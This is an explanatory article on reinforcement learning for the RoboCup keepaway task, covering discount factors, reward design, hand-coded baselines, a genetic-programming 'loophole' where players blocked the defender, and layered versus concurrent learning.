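A keeper could play keepaway perfectly without ever passing if nobody could take the ball from it. This may be possible against a single taker, since one keeper can hold off one taker indefinitely, according to *Learning to Play Keepaway*, UT Austin's web page for the project. Both takers therefore have to go to the ball, and a keeper that only holds loses it to them after 4.8 seconds on average. But when both takers close in, they leave the other two keepers free, so a well-timed pass forces them to start the chase again. No extra penalty for holding is necessary, because holding too long ends the episode and with it the reward.

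*Reinforcement Learning for 3 vs. 2 Keepaway*, by Stone, Sutton and Singh, describes an earlier experiment in which the keepers learned to hold the ball all the time. The only reward was $-1$ when the team lost the ball. Without discounting, this penalty would count the same whenever it came, so learning to delay it required a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9 per step, the keepers never passed, presumably because the benefits of passing lay too far in the future.

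An invented example shows how this can happen. If a keeper holds the ball, its team loses it after 4.8 seconds, or 48 steps. If the keeper passes, the team has a one-in-ten chance of losing the ball after 1 second and otherwise keeps it for 15 seconds.

| Discount factor | Expected penalty for holding | Expected penalty for passing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.039 | hold |
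| 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.29 | pass |

Even when the task is only to keep possession, a poor discount factor can make the wrong policy look best. Passing gives much longer possession on average, 13.6 seconds against 4.8. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, a loss five seconds away hardly counts, so the small risk of losing the ball immediately outweighs the extra possession. The researchers switched to 0.99, and the keepers learned to pass. They also got good results with an undiscounted reward of 1 per step, which is equivalent to the elapsed-time reward that Stone and Sutton later used.

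### How long the keepers kept the ball

Stone and Sutton compared the learned policies with three fixed ones. The hand-coded policy held the ball until a taker came within 10 metres. It then passed if a teammate was in a better position and a decision tree for judging passes predicted success. The average possession times, in seconds, were:

| Policy | 15 m square | 20 m square | 25 m square |
|---|---|---|---|
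| Learned on a square of the same size | 11.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Hand-coded | 4.3 | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| Random choice | 4.2 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| Always hold | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.2 |

All eleven training runs on the 20-metre square beat the fixed policies, often within the first 1,000 episodes. The keepers seemed to learn quickly how long to hold the ball and more slowly when to pass and to whom. Their policies suited the size of square they had trained on. Keepers trained on a 25-metre square kept possession for only 6.3 seconds on a 15-metre one.

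The hand-coded policy was a weak baseline, hardly better than choosing at random on the 20-metre square. Stone, Sutton and Kuhlmann (2005), in *Reinforcement Learning for RoboCup Soccer Keepaway*, made the comparison harder. They gave the players the simulator's normal noisy and limited vision. A student also wrote a better passing rule and tried about 30 combinations of its two settings. On the 20-metre square, the learners averaged 10.4 seconds of possession, compared with 9.6 for the tuned rule and 8.2 for the same rule with its original settings.

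The tuned rule kept possession longer than the learners on larger squares (19.8 seconds to 18.2 at 30 metres), but not on smaller ones (6.1 seconds to 7.4 at 15 metres). Stone and colleagues suggest that a large square has an obvious solution, which is to wait for the takers and pass to the free teammate. On a small square, that rule passes too often and the passes go astray. The learners held the ball until the takers were about to reach it from both sides, then passed towards two teammates standing close together, so that the second could collect it if the first missed.

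Learning therefore saved the work of tuning a rule for each field, but its large lead in 2001 owed much to the poor hand-coded rule it was compared with. The times also depend on the players' ready-made skills. UT Austin lists 13.3 seconds for the same tuned rule with a later version of the players, and only 2.9 seconds for always holding the ball, so times from different versions are not comparable.

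### What good keepaway leaves out

The square has no goals, and a keeper has no reason to move the ball upfield. The keepers also never have to defend, since the episode stops when they lose the ball. The researchers described the next big challenge, after keepaway with full teams, as letting play continue when the ball is lost so that the two teams swap roles. Keepers followed a hand-written rule to find space, although players in a real match spend far more time finding space than deciding what to do with the ball.

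Possession is still useful in soccer, and Stone's team used a hand-coded form of eleven-a-side keepaway when it finished third in the simulation league in 2000. But a full team must also decide when to give up safe possession for a chance to score, and the keepaway reward does not address that decision.

The same narrowness makes keepaway a convenient test of learning methods. Stone and colleagues argued that players can learn the whole task, but that simple solutions fall short. Bai, Russell and Chen (2017) described keepaway as a widely used benchmark and applied a method in which people write part of the policy and the players learn the rest.

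### Other rewards for keeping the ball

Most researchers who took up keepaway kept the original reward. Arai and Tanaka (2006) questioned it in *Experimental Analysis of Reward Design for Continuing Task in Multiagent Domains*. They noted that the game has no final goal, so it is unclear when to give a reward, and that several keepers contribute to each spell of possession, so it is unclear how to share it. In their experiments, the choice of reward greatly affected how the keepers behaved, and a new reward led to better keepaway than the conventional one.

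Arai expands on the second difficulty in *Effects of Shaping a Reward on Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, explaining that giving each keeper more reward does not always lengthen the team's possession. Arai calls individual rewards a "double-edged sword" because good ones encourage cooperation more than a shared reward does, but bad ones leave the team worse off than a shared reward would.

A reward that counts only a keeper's own time on the ball can favor holding it when a pass would be better for the team. A keeper under pressure might be able to hold the ball for two more seconds before losing it, or pass at once to a teammate who can keep it for six. Holding earns this keeper two and passing earns it nothing. Balch's robots faced a similar conflict between their own reward and the team's result. Stone and Sutton's reward avoids this particular conflict because it also credits the passer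 for the time after a pass.

In *A Reinforcement Learning for a Ball Holding Task*, Akiyama, Okayama and Nakashima compared four rewards for a smaller problem, in which one player had to hold the ball against one opponent. The player stayed in place and kicked the ball between 12 points around its body. The episode ended when the ball left the player's reach.

| Penalty at the end | Reward at each step | Result after 50,000 episodes |
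|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Worse |
| 50 divided by the number of steps survived | From −8 with the ball on the opponent's side to 4 with the ball on the far side | Joint best |
| 50 divided by the number of steps survived | 1 if the opponent cannot kick the ball, −1 if it can | Worse |
| An amount that grows with the number of episodes played | None | Joint best |

The reward for keeping the ball on the far side constantly guided the player on where to put it, but a growing penalty at the end worked about as well without that guidance. The third reward comes closest to counting safe steps, yet it was among the worse ones, and Akiyama and colleagues do not explain why. With the second reward, the learner held the ball longer than the hand-written method of the RoboCup 2011 runners-up did. Still, the averages stayed below about 13 steps, or 1.3 seconds, whereas UT Austin's keepers could keep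 the ball from a single taker indefinitely. Findings about holding the ball with one set of players may therefore not apply to another.

### Learning to pass before learning keepaway

Keepaway also served as a small test of staged training. In *Layered Learning in Genetic Programming for a Cooperative Robot Soccer Problem*, Gustafson and Hsu evolved three players against one defender on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The defender moved twice as fast as the players, and the ball twice as fast as the defender. Gustafson and Hsu counted a turnover for each time step, out of 200, in which the defender was within one square of the ball. The players' score was the number of turnovers, so lower was better.

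In early runs, the players crowded around the ball and blocked the defender's way to it. This looked like the Maryland team's kiddie soccer, but here it was a good solution to the task as defined, because it kept the defender away from the ball. Hsu and Gustafson call it a "loophole" in *Genetic Programming and Multi-Agent Layered Learning by Reinforcements*, a follow-up to the first experiment. They removed it by changing the rules instead of the score. A blocked defender could now swap places with a neighbouring player who did not have the ball. The best players then spread out and passed to open teammates. A reward that matches the stated task exactly can still produce play the designer doesn't want if the simulated game allows something the designer did not anticipate.

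For staged training, the population first evolved without a defender and earned credit for each pass that landed within three squares of a teammate. Its last generation then became the starting population for keepaway. All runs lasted 101 generations in total, and the results are averages over ten runs with 4,000 programs each:

| Generations on passing | What went on to keepaway | Turnovers by the best program |
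|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.0 |
| 40 | Copies of the best passer | 19.3 |
| 40 | The whole population | 9.0 |
| 20 | The whole population | 7.3 |
| 10 | The whole population | 5.8 |

Copying only the best passer more than doubled the number of turnovers. A program that passes well on an empty field may be poor at avoiding a defender, and a population of identical copies has little variety to evolve from. In the other rows, a short first stage worked better. Passing scores stopped improving after about 15 generations, so the rest of a 40-generation stage took time away from keepaway without teaching the players much.

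The evidence for staging is weaker than the last row suggests. Results without staging had a standard deviation of 5.0 between runs, so with only ten runs of each kind, the gap of 3.2 turnovers could be due to luck. The researchers also chose the 10-generation stage after longer ones had shown less benefit. When Hsu and Gustafson tried ten lengths with half the population, the best was 35 generations, with 7.3 turnovers, while 30 and 40 gave about 13. Such large differences between neighbouring lengths suggest a lot of noise.

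### Freezing skills or letting them go on learning

Stone and Veloso's original layered learning froze the lower skills, but Gustafson and Hsu's programs could change freely in the second stage. Whiteson and Stone (2003), in *Concurrent Layered Learning*, saw a problem with freezing skills that depend on each other. It is hard to train a passer without knowing how its teammates will move to receive the ball, and hard to train a receiver before anyone can pass to it. They therefore let lower skills keep learning alongside higher ones.

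In *Evolving Soccer Keepaway Players through Task Decomposition* (2005), Whiteson, Kohl and colleagues tested this idea more fully. Three simulated robots, the keepers, played against one taker on a circular field and earned a point for each completed pass. They could not grip the ball, which bounced off them, so this version left out the choice between holding and passing. A genetic algorithm evolved the weights of the keepers' neural networks. The taker started at 10% of the keepers' speed and gained 5 percentage points whenever the population averaged more than two passes per game.

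A single network that had to learn everything at once never got past the slowest taker. The researchers therefore divided the task into four skills, each with its own network: intercepting the ball, passing, judging passes and getting open. In the easier version of the experiment, a hand-written decision tree chose which skill to use. In the harder version, a fifth network, the switch network, had to learn this choice as well. They compared three ways of training the networks, with seven runs of each:

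| Method | With the hand-written tree | With the switch network |
|---|---|---|
| Coevolution: all skills learn together in keepaway games | Best, reaching the fastest taker | Little better than a single network |
| Layered learning: each skill learns in turn, mostly in its own drill, and is then frozen | Better than a hand-coded team, but behind the other two methods | Better than coevolution, but behind the hand-coded team |
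| Concurrent layered learning: the same drills, but all skills learn together in the final stage | Nearly as good as coevolution, also reaching the fastest taker | Best, and the only method to beat the hand-coded team |

The interception drill shows how extra guidance can hold players back. Coevolved players learned to approach the ball at an angle, which took longer but put them in a better position for the next pass. Frozen interceptors could not learn this because their drill rewarded them only for reaching the ball quickly. Stone's interception drill of the 1990s, by contrast, counted saves but gave no credit for speed.

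Whiteson and colleagues distinguish between guidance, which encourages a learner to try certain solutions first, and constraints, which rule other solutions out. A drill's reward is guidance as long as the skill can still change after the drill, but freezing the skill turns any mistake in the reward into a constraint. The players in concurrent layered learning could correct such mistakes in the final stage, when only completed passes counted.

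With the hand-written tree, the players needed no drills, and coevolution was easier to set up because nobody had to design any. Without the tree, the players had to learn the skills and how to choose between them at the same time, and the drills gave them a much better starting point. The players that used drills also had more training, with 325 extra generations for the lower skills in the harder version. This may account for part of their lead over coevolution there, though most drills were much shorter than full games. The extra training can't explain why players with frozen skills did worse in the easier version, since they had extra training too.
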